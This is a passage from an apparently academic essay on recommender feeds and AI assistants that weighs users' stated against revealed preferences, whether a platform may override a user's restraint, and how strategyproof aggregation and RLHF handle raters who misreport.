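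Users' likes and reposts fit their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, probably because people often reply to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues think this weighting may teach the algorithm to keep showing people what they object to, but they haven't tested the explanation, and their data on likes, reposts and replies come from only 961 actions by 149 people. If they are right, part of the gap between engagement and endorsement comes from how a platform weighs different actions, and the platform could close that part by changing the weights, without asking users anything.

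### Limits people set and films they put off

A survey answer doesn't commit people to anything, so they give stronger evidence that they want to act differently from how they usually do when they restrict their own future choices. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave smartphone users a tool for limiting their own screen time. Of those who got it, 78 percent set limits tight enough to restrict their use, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

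Most of these people evidently wanted to use their phones less than they expected they would without help, so it is hard to dismiss the gossip viewer's restraint as an oddity. But the limits control how long people use an app, not what it shows them. Someone might want twenty minutes of pure gossip and then a locked screen, which a feed of documentaries would not give her. The fall in screen time also shows that people's earlier decision to set limits prevailed over their later urge to keep using the app, but we need a separate argument that this made them better off.

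People also make plans that they don't carry out. Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman studied customers of an online DVD rental service in a 2009 paper called *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*. The customers kept worthy films, such as documentaries, longer than films that were simply fun. They apparently ordered the worthy films expecting to be in the mood for them later, but often weren't.

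A feed built only from endorsed preferences can leave a user worse off. If someone who watches gossip but asks for documentaries gets only documentaries and doesn't watch them, she has neither the pleasure of gossip nor the benefit of documentaries, and she may switch to another app that offers gossip. But an unwatched film doesn't show that the wish to see it was insincere. A customer who orders a documentary and doesn't watch it may have been too tired that week, in which case her plan still expresses what she endorses. Or she may have misjudged how much effort she wanted to spend on a film after work, in which case she has learned something and her next order should include fewer documentaries.

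### Experiments with feeds since 2025

Several newer studies build feeds from what people say they want and let them try the result. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described what they wanted in an interview approved of 56 percent of the posts in the resulting feed and disapproved of 22 percent, compared with 50 and 28 percent in a baseline feed. Participants who filled in a structured specification by hand rated their feeds no better than the baseline, within the margin of error. As in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, the gain was real but modest, and people judged the posts right after designing the feed, when their stated wishes were fresh in their minds.

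*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension on YouTube Shorts for ten days. The extension prompts people to say what they want more or less of while they watch. It then adds and removes videos and sends YouTube simulated signals of interest on their behalf. A comparison group used a version that did these things only when the user took the initiative. Videos that users said they wanted made up 49 percent of the feed with the full version and 20 percent with the comparison version.

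The viewing times are more informative here than the make-up of the feed, because people may ask for worthy films and then never watch them. Users of the full version spent 59 percent of their viewing time on videos they had said they wanted, which is more than those videos' share of the feed. At least over ten days, they didn't ignore what they had asked for. But only 15 people took part, and people can watch what they asked for without being better off.

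Other recent work is related to this question but doesn't answer it. In one experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people tried to tell which of two feeds was ranked by a value important to them. They were judging what the feeds contained, not whether the feeds did them good. The participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* designed feeds for imagined people, not for themselves.

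The largest experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to one of five alternative feed rankings or to the platform's own for six months. The alternative rankings were designed to produce effects that researchers considered good for society, such as less polarization, rather than to match what each user endorsed. The experiment shows that outsiders can test rankings on real platforms with a browser extension. Researchers could use the same method to compare an ordinary feed with one ranked by each user's endorsed preferences, over a period long enough to see whether people tire of what they endorsed, which none of these newer studies did.

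### Which self each measure consults

These studies disagree less about the facts than their varied results suggest. People click on tempting items more and enjoy them more, but they rate their time as better spent on items they ideally want. Whether people are better off with the items they ideally want depends on the measure, and each measure favors either what tempts them or what they ideally want.

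| Measure | When she gives it | Which self it mostly consults |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and viewing time | While the item tempts her | Impulsive |
| Enjoyment | Just afterward | Both |
| Time well spent | Afterward, looking back | Reflective |
| Willingness to pay | Before future use | Mostly reflective |
| Continued use | Each time she opens the app | Reflective or habitual |
| Limits she sets herself | In advance | Reflective |

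Clicks give extra weight to impulses because users click when an impulse is strongest. Users sometimes resist the impulse, but a count of clicks can't distinguish restraint from boredom.

People may value enjoyment on reflection as well as in the moment. Participants in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues rated their enjoyment after they had finished reading, with no further temptation in front of them, and still gave higher ratings to the articles they actually wanted. So a person can calmly report that the scandal was more fun and the finance tips a better use of her time, and mean both. Watson's example of a celibate man who sees some good in sex also shows that people can see value in a pleasure on reflection. A company that looks only at whether people thought their time well spent may therefore leave out something else they value.

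Willingness to pay is a useful measure because people must weigh the service against other things they could buy. But people with more money can offer more for the same benefit, and the question here was hypothetical. Almost half the participants in an earlier pilot said they would pay nothing, so the average depends heavily on a minority. People may also pay for a feed because they can't resist it, even if they wouldn't choose it on reflection.

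Continued use seems a more neutral measure because people can leave a service they don't value, but they also open apps out of habit or because a friend has sent them a link. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues leaves out these reasons. It assumes that the reflective self decides whether to return, so a user who keeps coming back must expect to benefit. Khambatta and colleagues asked people whether they would use the service again but didn't observe whether they did. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that ranking partly by users' survey answers can improve retention. If it does, companies may have less reason to worry about ranking by endorsed preferences than the loss of clicks suggests, but higher retention wouldn't show that the users who stay are better off.

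None of the measures is neutral, and averaging them would not help, because someone would have to choose the weights. Sometimes a company doesn't need to choose among them. Khambatta and colleagues found that recommendations based on actual preferences and those based on ideal preferences both beat random ones on every measure, so a company can drop the random ones without deciding which kind of preference to follow. But choosing between actual and ideal recommendations does require a judgment about the measures, because each kind does better on some of them. Lerman recommends that researchers combine behavioral data with direct measures of well-being, which would at least reveal such conflicts.

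None of these studies tested what happens when people hold back from clicking. Their participants rated articles, judged tweets, set limits or let software send signals for them. People who hold back may benefit more than others from the feed they ask for, because they care enough about it to give something up, or they may benefit less, because they already manage their temptations well.

A platform could run an experiment to test whether people are better off with the feed they say they want. It could identify users who regularly skip items that people with similar histories watch, and give half of them a feed without those items for a month and the other half a feed with them. It could then swap the two groups for another month and ask everyone which feed they want to keep. They would have tried both by then, so their answers would be better informed than a wish for a feed they had never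 used.

The platform should ask each person twice which feed they want, once in the morning and once late at night in the middle of a session. If the gossip viewer gives the same answer both times, there is no conflict to settle. If she chooses documentaries in the morning and gossip at night, the platform has found a conflict that its logs could not show, but someone still has to decide which answer counts.

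## When a system may overrule the user's restraint

Suppose a platform has asked the gossip viewer twice what she wants to watch, and she chose documentaries in the morning and gossip at midnight. Its model also correctly predicts that she would enjoy most of the clips she skips. The platform still has to choose what to show her tonight.

The platform can become more accurate and still respect her control over her own choices if it only corrects how it interprets her skips. Overriding her choice puts its prediction that she will enjoy a clip ahead of her decision not to see it. A better prediction wouldn't resolve this conflict, because she already knew she would enjoy the clip when she decided against it.

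### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice isn't really voluntary, for example because the person lacks information or is under pressure. If it's unclear whether the choice is voluntary, he may also interfere for just long enough to find out. A hard paternalist also interferes with choices that a competent adult makes freely and knowingly. The standard example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. A soft paternalist stops him, tells him it is unsafe, and lets him go if he still wants to cross, whereas a hard paternalist holds him back even then.

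If an Instagram user skips cat videos because they wrongly think that watching one will fill their feed with cats, a soft paternalist would tell them how the app works and then respect their choice. The gossip viewer already knows how the app works and has thought about what she wants. Serving her gossip because she would have more fun is an unusual form of hard paternalism. Paternalists mostly try to keep people away from indulgences like cigarettes and sugar, whereas this app would push one on someone who had declined it.

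Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and a feed doesn't force anyone to watch. A user who has refused a kind of clip many times can scroll past it, but she has to refuse it again, perhaps when she is tired. Showing it to her interferes less than a legal ban would, but it needs the same kind of justification.

Both sides of the dispute can claim to be soft paternalists, because each can argue that the choice it would overrule wasn't fully voluntary. Those who trust her restraint can point to her exhaustion when she clicked at midnight, while those who trust the impulse can argue that she may have skipped out of guilt she learned as a child.

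### Which self to help

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) asks which side an outsider should take when a person wants one thing now and will want the opposite later. If he expects to want the late movie when he books a hotel room, he normally makes sure there is a television. But he may instead ask for a room without one because he expects to want the movie, and he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. The gossip viewer is like the traveler who asks for no television, and an app that serves her the clips because she will watch them is like a hotel that sends one up anyway.

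In familiar cases, people side with the self that asked for help. A friend who promised to keep a drunk man's car keys will have to explain himself to the sober man tomorrow. Schelling gives several reasons to discount the self that resists the help. A drowsy person can't fully picture the consequences of staying in bed, an infatuated person sees one value and little else, and someone "captured" by television or a puzzle may need only an interruption. A user who spends a night watching gossip clips seems closest to the captured person.

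Schelling also reports that the philosopher Jon Elster suggested a basis for deciding which of the two selves is authentic: usually only one of them plans ahead and tries to constrain the other. That test nearly always favors restraint, since steering is a form of planning. But the other self can plan too. Schelling notes that people can be as sneaky as addicts in getting back to an unfinished puzzle, and a user might open a second account at midnight to get around her own restrictions.

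Other cases are less clear. When a girl starves herself to be thin, we lose our usual sympathy for abstinence. Some attempts to quit smoking are so likely to fail that Schelling thinks giving in may be better than a fruitless struggle. People who bind themselves to daily exercise or piano practice might find it boring and regret the commitment.

Schelling distrusts his own verdicts as well. He thinks the person who sets the alarm does appreciate how unpleasant getting up will be, but he isn't in bed when he says so. "I write only when I am awake," he notes, so the self that would rather sleep has no say. Designers also make their rules at a desk in the daytime. Later gratitude doesn't settle the matter either. In an old film of *Moby Dick*, Captain Ahab begs sailors to stop as they hold him down and the blacksmith burns his wound closed. Schelling at first thought this an easy case because,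 in Ahab's place, he would thank the sailors afterward. He came to doubt that his thanks would prove them right, since he would no longer be in pain when he gave them.

He concludes that looking for the one authentic self may be a mistake, because both selves may be authentic. In that case, an outsider has to be fair to two people with opposite needs. If only one is authentic and we don't know which, we have to weigh how likely each error is and how much harm it would do.

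### No perfect chooser inside

Many economists hope to avoid taking sides by working out what a person would choose with full information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification and argue that it assumes a perfectly rational chooser inside each of us. It treats ordinary psychology as a faulty shell around that chooser, so that subtracting the faults reveals what the person really wants.

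Infante and colleagues test the idea on an imaginary man, Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is more prominently displayed. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his knowledge, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but Infante and colleagues know of no procedure that must turn these facts into a single ranking. If reason leaves the question open, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does, and removing Joe's limitations has not uncovered a hidden preference for either food.

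This counts against serving the suppressed impulse on the grounds that the gossip viewer would "really" want gossip if she were free of guilt. It counts equally against saying that she "really" wants documentaries and would always choose them if she were never tired or tempted. Both claims treat her true preference as whatever remains once certain faults are removed, but they remove different faults. Requiring complete self-control already favors documentaries. We also can't simply treat the slow, reflective part of the mind as the true chooser. Infante and colleagues argue that this part evolved later than the automatic part and may mainly support it, so we have no reason to assume that it has a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own.

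However, the critique still allows that some choices are mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes one when it pays more than it needs to for the same electricity. They also allow that a model with two competing systems may suit a drug user who keeps trying to quit. The gossip viewer is more like the drug user than like Joe, who never decided anything about cake. Her decision is a fact about her even if there is no perfect chooser inside her.

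Some defenders of purification think it doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes to base it on structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together. But the gossip viewer's attitudes would fit together if she lost either her resolution or her taste for gossip, so an app couldn't use this standard alone to decide which to serve.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest approach. A doctor who has to decide for an unconscious patient may tidy up the patient's inconsistent answers without claiming that the patient held the tidier preferences all along. A platform could likewise adopt a rule for users who want conflicting things and present it as the company's own.

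### Using only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, try to respect choices without asking what lies behind them. They separate the options from the circumstances in which someone chooses, such as the time of day or the order of a list. They then rank one option above another only if the choices never conflict:

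x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances

Suppose the options for tonight's feed are documentaries, gossip and detergent advertisements. The gossip viewer picks documentaries over gossip in the morning and gossip over documentaries at midnight, but she always prefers either to the advertisements. Documentaries and gossip then both rank above advertisements, and neither ranks above the other. The platform should drop the advertisements and, as Bernheim and Rangel put it, "live with whatever ambiguity remains". They prove that any ranking that separates more options than this one must overrule some choice.

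The two choices conflict only if they are about the same feed. If she chose a morning feed in the morning and a midnight feed at midnight, she might just have been in different moods. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. The researchers varied both the hour of the choice and the hour of delivery. For the same delivery hour, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks. A platform could similarly vary when users choose a feed and when they receive it. But as Infante and colleagues say of the snacks, finding that people choose differently when hungry doesn't show which choice is right.

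The platform has to show her something tonight, so it can't leave the ambiguity unresolved for long. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst set some choices aside, such as those made when a person couldn't take in the relevant information. The platform would show documentaries if it set aside her midnight choice, and gossip if it set aside her morning choice. Bernheim and Rangel give an argument for each choice. One made in advance is free of temptation, but people may fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them and may overthink it from a distance. They say choice patterns alone can't resolve this, and they want anyone who sets choices aside to state the reasons explicitly.

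### A rule for deciding under uncertainty

Schelling's two errors can be turned into a rule. Let p be the probability that the user does not endorse her restraint. If the app defers to her, it makes an error with probability p. If it overrides her, it makes an error with probability 1 − p. Suppose that deferring wrongly costs her 1 and overriding wrongly costs her 4. The app should then override only if

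p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4, which means p > 0.8

When p is 0.7, deferring has an expected loss of 0.7 and overriding has one of 1.2, so the app should defer. When p is 0.9, the expected losses are 0.9 and 0.4, so it should override. In general, the app should override when p is greater than the loss from wrongly overriding divided by the sum of the losses from wrongly overriding and wrongly deferring.

A company could easily misuse this rule by confusing p, the probability that the user doesn't endorse her restraint, with the probability that she would enjoy the clip. Suppose that 30 percent of users who resist tempting clips don't endorse their restraint. If the app then finds a 95 percent chance that gossip tempts this user, p should barely change, because everyone in the group is tempted, including those who fully endorse holding back. To raise p from 0.3 to above 0.8, the app would need evidence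 more than nine times as likely to come from someone who doesn't endorse her restraint as from someone who does. Engagement data will seldom be that informative, because there are limits to what behavior can show about what people want.

The rule is a form of soft paternalism. If it is certain that she endorses her restraint, p is zero and the app should never override her, however much fun she is missing. Someone who thinks pleasure matters regardless of her opinion of it would count the missed fun as a reason against deferring even in that case, and could end up defending hard paternalism.

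The app can also ask her. If the annoyance of being asked is a loss of 0.2 to her and she answers truthfully, asking is better than deferring when p is above 0.2, and better than overriding when p is below 0.95. This leaves few cases in which the app should override her without asking.

### What makes an error costly

The ratio of 4 to 1 is only an illustration, and the right ratio depends partly on how easily she can undo each error. She can usually search for gossip that the app wrongly leaves out, but if the app wrongly brings gossip back, she has to resist every clip, and the app may record any click as evidence that it was right. Deferring to a user's restraint can also be hard to undo when she doesn't know what she is missing.

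Whether the app shows her what it is doing also matters. She can correct it at once if it labels a clip as something she usually skips and offers to leave such clips out. Without any notice, she may not realize that her skips have stopped working. The invented figures below show how the threshold changes, with the loss from deferring wrongly set at 1.

| What the app does | Cost of overriding wrongly | Override only if p exceeds |
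|---|---|---|
| Shows one labeled clip, with a button to stop them | 1 | 0.50 |
| Shows a clip now and then, unexplained | 4 | 0.80 |
| Fills the feed with gossip for weeks, unexplained | 19 | 0.95 |

Whether the operator profits is harder to fit into the rule. Profit alone doesn't count against a product, and an unwanted clip takes up the same amount of the viewer's evening whether or not the company earns anything from it. But a baker profits by selling customers the bread they asked for, whereas here the company earns more by concluding that its user didn't mean what she did.

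Profit is a problem mainly because it makes the company's estimate of p less trustworthy. Suppose the company puts p at 0.85, just over the threshold. If its interest in viewing time has led it to overstate the odds by a factor of two, the true figure is about 0.74, and it should defer. Schelling raises a similar worry about relatives who help a dying patient decide whether to go on living. Even a well-meaning relative may be unable to keep his own interests out of his judgment of what the patient wants.

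Secrecy and profit are worse together. Brown discusses scholars who define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities for the manipulator's ends. One of their examples is a leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people feel "stressed" or "anxious", information the company could have used to target advertisements at them. An app that secretly shows the gossip viewer the clips she finds hardest to resist, and profits from her viewing, fits that definition even if its designers believe they are helping her.

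A company could make its estimates more credible by letting outsiders check them and by fixing the threshold before it sees the effect on revenue. It could also report how often it overrides users in each direction. If it often decides that people's skips don't reflect what they want, but never decides this about their two-hour binges, it is probably basing its decisions on revenue.

### Hard cases

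The man who skips videos about his football club because a jealous partner goes through his phone doesn't endorse this restraint, so p might be 0.95. With costs of 1 and 4, the app would override him under the rule. That would be a serious mistake because the videos would appear on the screen his partner checks, which puts the cost of overriding him far above 4. He also wants his skips to work, even though he wishes he didn't need them. The rule gives the right answer only if the app has information about the partner, and it usually won't.

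This kind of pressure could grow if platforms made restraint official. Schelling's strongest objection to legally binding vows is that others could coerce people into making them. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilized. If an app let users lock a subject out of their feeds and prove it to others, an employer or a spouse could demand that they do so.

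The man whose schoolmates mocked him for liking romantic films no longer faces that threat. If he has merely absorbed their scorn, he may not endorse his restraint, but the app can't infer this from his skips. If it estimates p at 0.6, it should defer to his restraint, though it could tell him that he can browse such films without affecting his recommendations.

Compulsive self-denial causes a different problem. Suppose a woman with an eating disorder skips recipe videos that appeal to her. She may sincerely defend this when asked in a calm moment, so p is low and the app should defer. But the rule assumes that her endorsement carries authority, and it may not if her illness has shaped her judgment. A soft paternalist could therefore justify stepping in, but it doesn't follow that the app should serve her recipes. They could help or distress her, and a feed is no substitute for treatment.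 The app can avoid promoting extreme dieting videos to her without relying on a guess about what she wants.

A user may also stop standing by a resolution while the system still enforces it. Suppose that a user swore off gossip in January two years ago, that the app has shown her none since, and that 8 percent of such resolutions lapse each month. The chance that she no longer stands by hers is 63 percent after a year and passes 80 percent after 20 months. The app would do better to remind her of the resolution and ask whether it still holds than to bring gossip back on these figures alone. Schelling points out that the law often guards against hasty decisions by requiring a delay, and an app could do the same by letting a request made at midnight take effect the next day. This would protect her from a passing impulse without blocking a real change of mind.

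Hard paternalism is easier to defend for children. Infante and colleagues describe a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child isn't making a mistake, since the pleasure is real and the child can't yet understand the reasons against it, but the parent openly decides for the child. Similarly, if a ten-year-old girl loves a cartoon but skips it because her classmates call it babyish, her parents might decide that she should ignore her classmates and watch it. But her age doesn't give the same authority to a company that profits when she watches.

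### Is deferring neutral?

One objection is that a platform can't simply defer to its users, because it has already decided which of their actions count. In the simplified formula that Brown quotes, someone chose to give a share ten times the weight of a like. The designers have also decided how much a skip will matter before the gossip viewer skips anything.

Infante and colleagues discuss a similar argument about cafeterias by the law professor Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. The director has to put some food at the front, and customers will take more of whatever is there. If they have no firm preferences apart from the display, she can't give them what they would have chosen on their own. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she may as well arrange the food as she thinks best for them.

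They are right that no arrangement is neutral, and this also undermines the defense that an ordinary feed merely gives people what they click on. But a director who has to put something at the front is different from one who moves the cake there after a customer has asked her to keep it out of sight. The request gives her information she lacked when she first laid out the food. A skip is a much less clear request, which is a reason to check what it means rather than ignore it.

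Infante and colleagues suggest thinking of public decision-makers as agents who act for citizens, rather than as planners in charge of their welfare. Citizens may want their agents to respect their choices even when they know those choices depend on how someone presents the options. On this view, a platform acting for its users should tell them which actions it counts and let them change how much each one counts. The gossip viewer could then tell it to give her skips more weight than her midnight clicks, or to stop doing so if she changes her mind.

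## What changes when many users train the same system

If the gossip viewer can tell an app to give her skips more weight than her midnight clicks, other people's feeds may change too. Most recommenders use pooled learning, meaning they train on many users' behavior, so one person's actions affect what others receive. The size of that effect depends on the recommender's design.

Suppose an app keeps a separate model for each person and learns about her only from what she does. If she skips a gossip clip to steer her feed, she misses the clip and gets the changed feed, and nobody else is affected. Her restraint is then a form of self-government, and only a paternalist would have grounds to object.

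Real feeds usually use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the behavior of similar users. In an invented example, an app shows gossip to a new user if the ten people most like him open at least 40 percent of such clips on average. All ten enjoy gossip and would naturally open half the clips. If two hold back and open only 10 percent, the average is 42 percent and he still gets gossip. If a third does the same, the average falls to 38 percent and he doesn't. The third person only wanted to see less gossip in her own feed, but she has also taken it away from a stranger who would have enjoyed it and never decided to give it up.

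Companies commonly train an AI assistant on people's ratings of its answers and then give all their customers the same model. A student learning to program might rate complete solutions down and hints up because she is tempted to copy the solutions. If the company used her ratings only for her, she would get the tutor she wants. But if it pools them with other people's, they also affect the answers given to a working engineer who needs finished code. Her preference is just as sincere in that case, but wanting to change her own habits gives her no special right to decide what he gets.

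### Five people and one feed

Five housemates share an account on a video service, which asks each of them how much of the feed should be demanding videos, such as lectures and documentaries. They want 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The service can use the mean of their answers or the median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted.

| What they report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports what they want: 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 | 46 | 40 |
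| The person who wants 60 reports 100 | 54 | 40 |
| The person at 30 reports 60, which she endorses | 52 | 60 |

The person who wants 60 gains by exaggerating under the mean, because doing so moves the result from 46 to 54. The same lie doesn't change the median, because her honest answer was already above it. She could move the median only by reporting less than 40, which would move it further from 60. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting.

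The mean gets worse when everyone exaggerates. The two users who want more than 40 report 100, the other three report 0, and nobody can then get a better result by changing their report. The result is 40, the same as the median, but the five extreme reports give the service little information about what each person wants.

The median works here because people's preferences are assumed to be single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favorite point on a line and likes an option less the further it lies from that point in either direction. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which voters with such preferences report only their peaks. He showed that every such rule that is strategyproof, treats voters alike, and never picks an outcome when another would suit everyone better amounts to taking a median, possibly after adding some fixed ballots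 that no person casts.

These extra ballots, often called phantom votes, let the service tilt the outcome without giving anyone a reason to lie. If it adds two phantom votes at 0 and two at 100, they cancel out and the result is still 40. If it adds one at 0 and three at 100, the middle of the nine ballots is 60. Both rules are strategyproof, so someone has to choose between them on other grounds, such as how much the service should favor demanding videos.

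Temptation can make a person's preferences violate Moulin's condition. Suppose we replace the person at 30 with someone who would most like a feed of nothing but lectures, because then nothing would tempt her. If there must be light videos, she would rather have plenty, since with only a few she spends the evening hunting for them. So she likes 100 best but prefers 40 to 60. The median is 60 if she honestly reports 100 and 40 if she reports 0, so she gains by lying. People who hold back because they don't trust themselves may well have preferences of this shape.

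Without some such condition, no satisfactory rule exists. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and Mark Satterthwaite published a version of it two years later. The theorem applies to voting systems in which chance plays no part, voters may rank the options in any order, and at least three options can win. In any such system, either one voter always gets her way or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences.

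### Which self fills in the form

The person at 30 watches demanding videos 30 percent of the time when she follows her habits. On reflection she would prefer 60 percent, and she reports 60. Her report is honest even though it contradicts her whole viewing history, and the median rule lets the service trust it.

But the rule doesn't determine whether 60 is the right answer. It guarantees that she can't do better than report her peak, but her peak depends on whether she judges the feed by what she enjoys or by what she endorses. If the service asks her again at midnight and she answers 30, that report is honest too, and the median drops from 60 back to 40 for all five people. In a personal feed, her change of mind would affect only her. Here, the feed also shifts by 20 points for the housemate who wants 20 percent, depending on when the service asks her.

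The guarantee also applies only when reporting takes no effort. If the service infers the five answers from viewing and takes their median, she has to actually resist the light videos before the service counts her at 60. She may decide that it isn't worth the trouble and let it count her at 30. The service then uses her impulse as her answer, although she never misreported anything.

### Rating the answers of a shared assistant

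An assistant's behavior varies along more than one dimension, unlike the share of lectures in a feed. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends its account of rules like Moulin's to several dimensions, provided that preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants on one dimension doesn't depend on what happens on the others. People's wishes about an assistant may not meet this condition, since someone might want long answers only if they are friendly.

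*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training assistants. People compare pairs of answers, a program estimates from the comparisons what they value, and the company trains the model to produce answers that score well against that estimate. The paper assumes that each rater values a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the company wants the highest average satisfaction.

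One of the paper's proofs contains a small example, given here with invented names for the features. One rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A totals 1 and B totals 0.75, so the company trains the model to give A, and each rater gets 0.5. Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. Her rating of A becomes 0, so A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. She gets 0.75 and the other rater gets 0.

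One rater steered the system by faking a strong opinion about something she didn't care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with an existing training method, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, bring average satisfaction close to zero when it could have been close to the maximum.

However, making the method strategyproof can greatly reduce how well it satisfies raters. The paper proves that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, which is 1 percent for a hundred raters. The proof treats the training problem as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method must either always follow one rater, who may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or always choose between the same two behaviors, which may both be useless to everyone. More data doesn't help, because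 the limit doesn't come from estimation error.

These are worst cases, and the loss can be much smaller, as the example of the five housemates shows. Suppose each housemate loses one unit of satisfaction for every percentage point between the feed and their peak. Together they lose 90 units under the median of 40 and 96 under the honest mean of 46, so the strategyproof rule is better here. The mean can do better if large gaps reduce satisfaction disproportionately. When k is 1, the limit disappears because there are no other raters to outvote.

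Kleine Buening and colleagues then look for a compromise. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, together with a margin of error, and takes the median rater's weight for each feature. It then chooses the behavior that does best if the errors turn out as badly as they plausibly could. Leaving out constants, logarithms and some factors for how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviors, the guarantees look like this:

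gain from lying ≤ √(d/n)

loss of average satisfaction ≤ √(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. A rater can still gain by lying, but the gain shrinks as n grows. The first part of the loss comes from using a median when the goal is an average, and it shrinks with more raters. The second part comes from errors in the estimates and grows with more raters. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep this second part constant.

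The guarantees hold only if the model can vary each feature independently. If warmth takes extra words, the company can't increase warmth and brevity together, and the proof no longer applies. The paper also assumes that each rater has one true set of weights. The woman learning to program has two, one for evenings when she wants to learn and one for evenings when she wants to be finished, and taking the median over raters doesn't determine which set to use.

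### Exaggerating one's difference from the crowd

People may not behave naturally even when they have separate feeds and so don't have to compete over a single outcome. Haupt and colleagues show why this can happen even if the platform's goals exactly match its users'. Their platform records what people do during a short early phase, uses this to assign each person to a group, and then serves that group's favorite kind of content.

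The paper's main example has three kinds of clips: majority clips, niche clips for a minority, and mainstream clips that nearly everyone likes. The model's one free parameter can be set so that minority users like 90 percent of both niche and mainstream clips and none of the majority clips. The later feed counts for twice as much as the early phase. A user whose record shows that she watched mainstream clips but no niche ones gets the majority's feed, which is worthless to her if she belongs to the minority.

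If she watches whatever she likes, she has a 19 percent chance of leaving such a record, because the early phase is so short. She can remove this risk by skipping every mainstream clip. By doing so she loses 0.30 on the model's scale and gains 0.35, so she skips them all. She doesn't object to her taste for mainstream clips and gives them up only because of who else watches them, but in the log she looks just like someone resisting temptation.

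The paper also describes users who watch niche clips they dislike so that they look more like members of their group. The best tactic depends on how the platform classifies someone who has watched nothing. If the minority is large, a little over 40 percent of users in this example, the platform can classify that person as a minority user, so minority users only need to skip mainstream clips. If the minority is much smaller, the platform identifies its members only when they watch a niche clip, so they do better to watch every niche clip, including the one in ten they don't enjoy. In that case, majority users can watch just what they like, because the platform places people in the majority by default.

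The survey by Haupt and colleagues suggests that people do think about groups when they steer. When asked what they would watch to see less make-up content, most TikTok users chose football plays or weightlifting. Across such scenarios, more than half of respondents explained their choices by whether content was traditionally for men or for women, about a fifth cited other stereotypes, and only about a tenth cited how similar the content was. A man who wants fewer make-up videos may therefore watch football that bores him, which gives the platform training data that supports the stereotype.

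A user who distorts his behavior to steer the platform can also hurt others in his own group. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups of users, any member of a group that distorts its behavior would be at least as well off if the other members stopped. When everyone in a minority acts out a stereotype, the platform overestimates how extreme the group is. A member who behaves naturally then looks less like the rest of the group and is more likely to get the wrong feed, so she has to act out the stereotype too.

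A platform that expects all this does at least as well as one that takes behavior literally, because it could always choose the same policy. But to do better, it needs to know what people actually like, and its data is distorted. The paper therefore proposes changes that require less knowledge. In the example, nobody would have a reason to pretend if the platform showed everyone mainstream clips. Minority users would enjoy 90 percent of them, as much as they enjoy their own niche, and the share that majority users enjoy would fall from 100 percent to 90.

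The platform could also promise to ignore views of mainstream clips, like an automatic private mode. Minority users could then watch these clips freely, but the platform would have less information and might misclassify more of those users. Or it could assume the minority is larger than it appears in the data, which helps minority users but may give some majority users a feed they dislike. Finally, it could choose early clips that people enjoy and that also reveal their tastes, if such clips exist.

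### Why an average correction goes wrong

None of these proposals requires the platform to guess how much each person is exaggerating. A platform usually knows only the average exaggeration, which is not enough to subtract the right amount for each person.

In the housemates example, suppose the person who wants 60 reports 100. She overstates by 40 and the other four report honestly, so the average overstatement is 8. If the service subtracts 8 from every report, it gets 12, 22, 32, 92 and 72. The mean is 46, which is correct, but each individual figure is wrong. If the housemates now get separate feeds based on these figures, the four honest people each get 8 points too little and the exaggerator gets 32 too much.

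The same problem appears in the music player experiment. Expecting recommendations led users to give more ratings, and the increase was about three times as large among frequent users of music services as among other users. Subtracting the average increase from everyone's total would still overcount the frequent users and would undercount the others.

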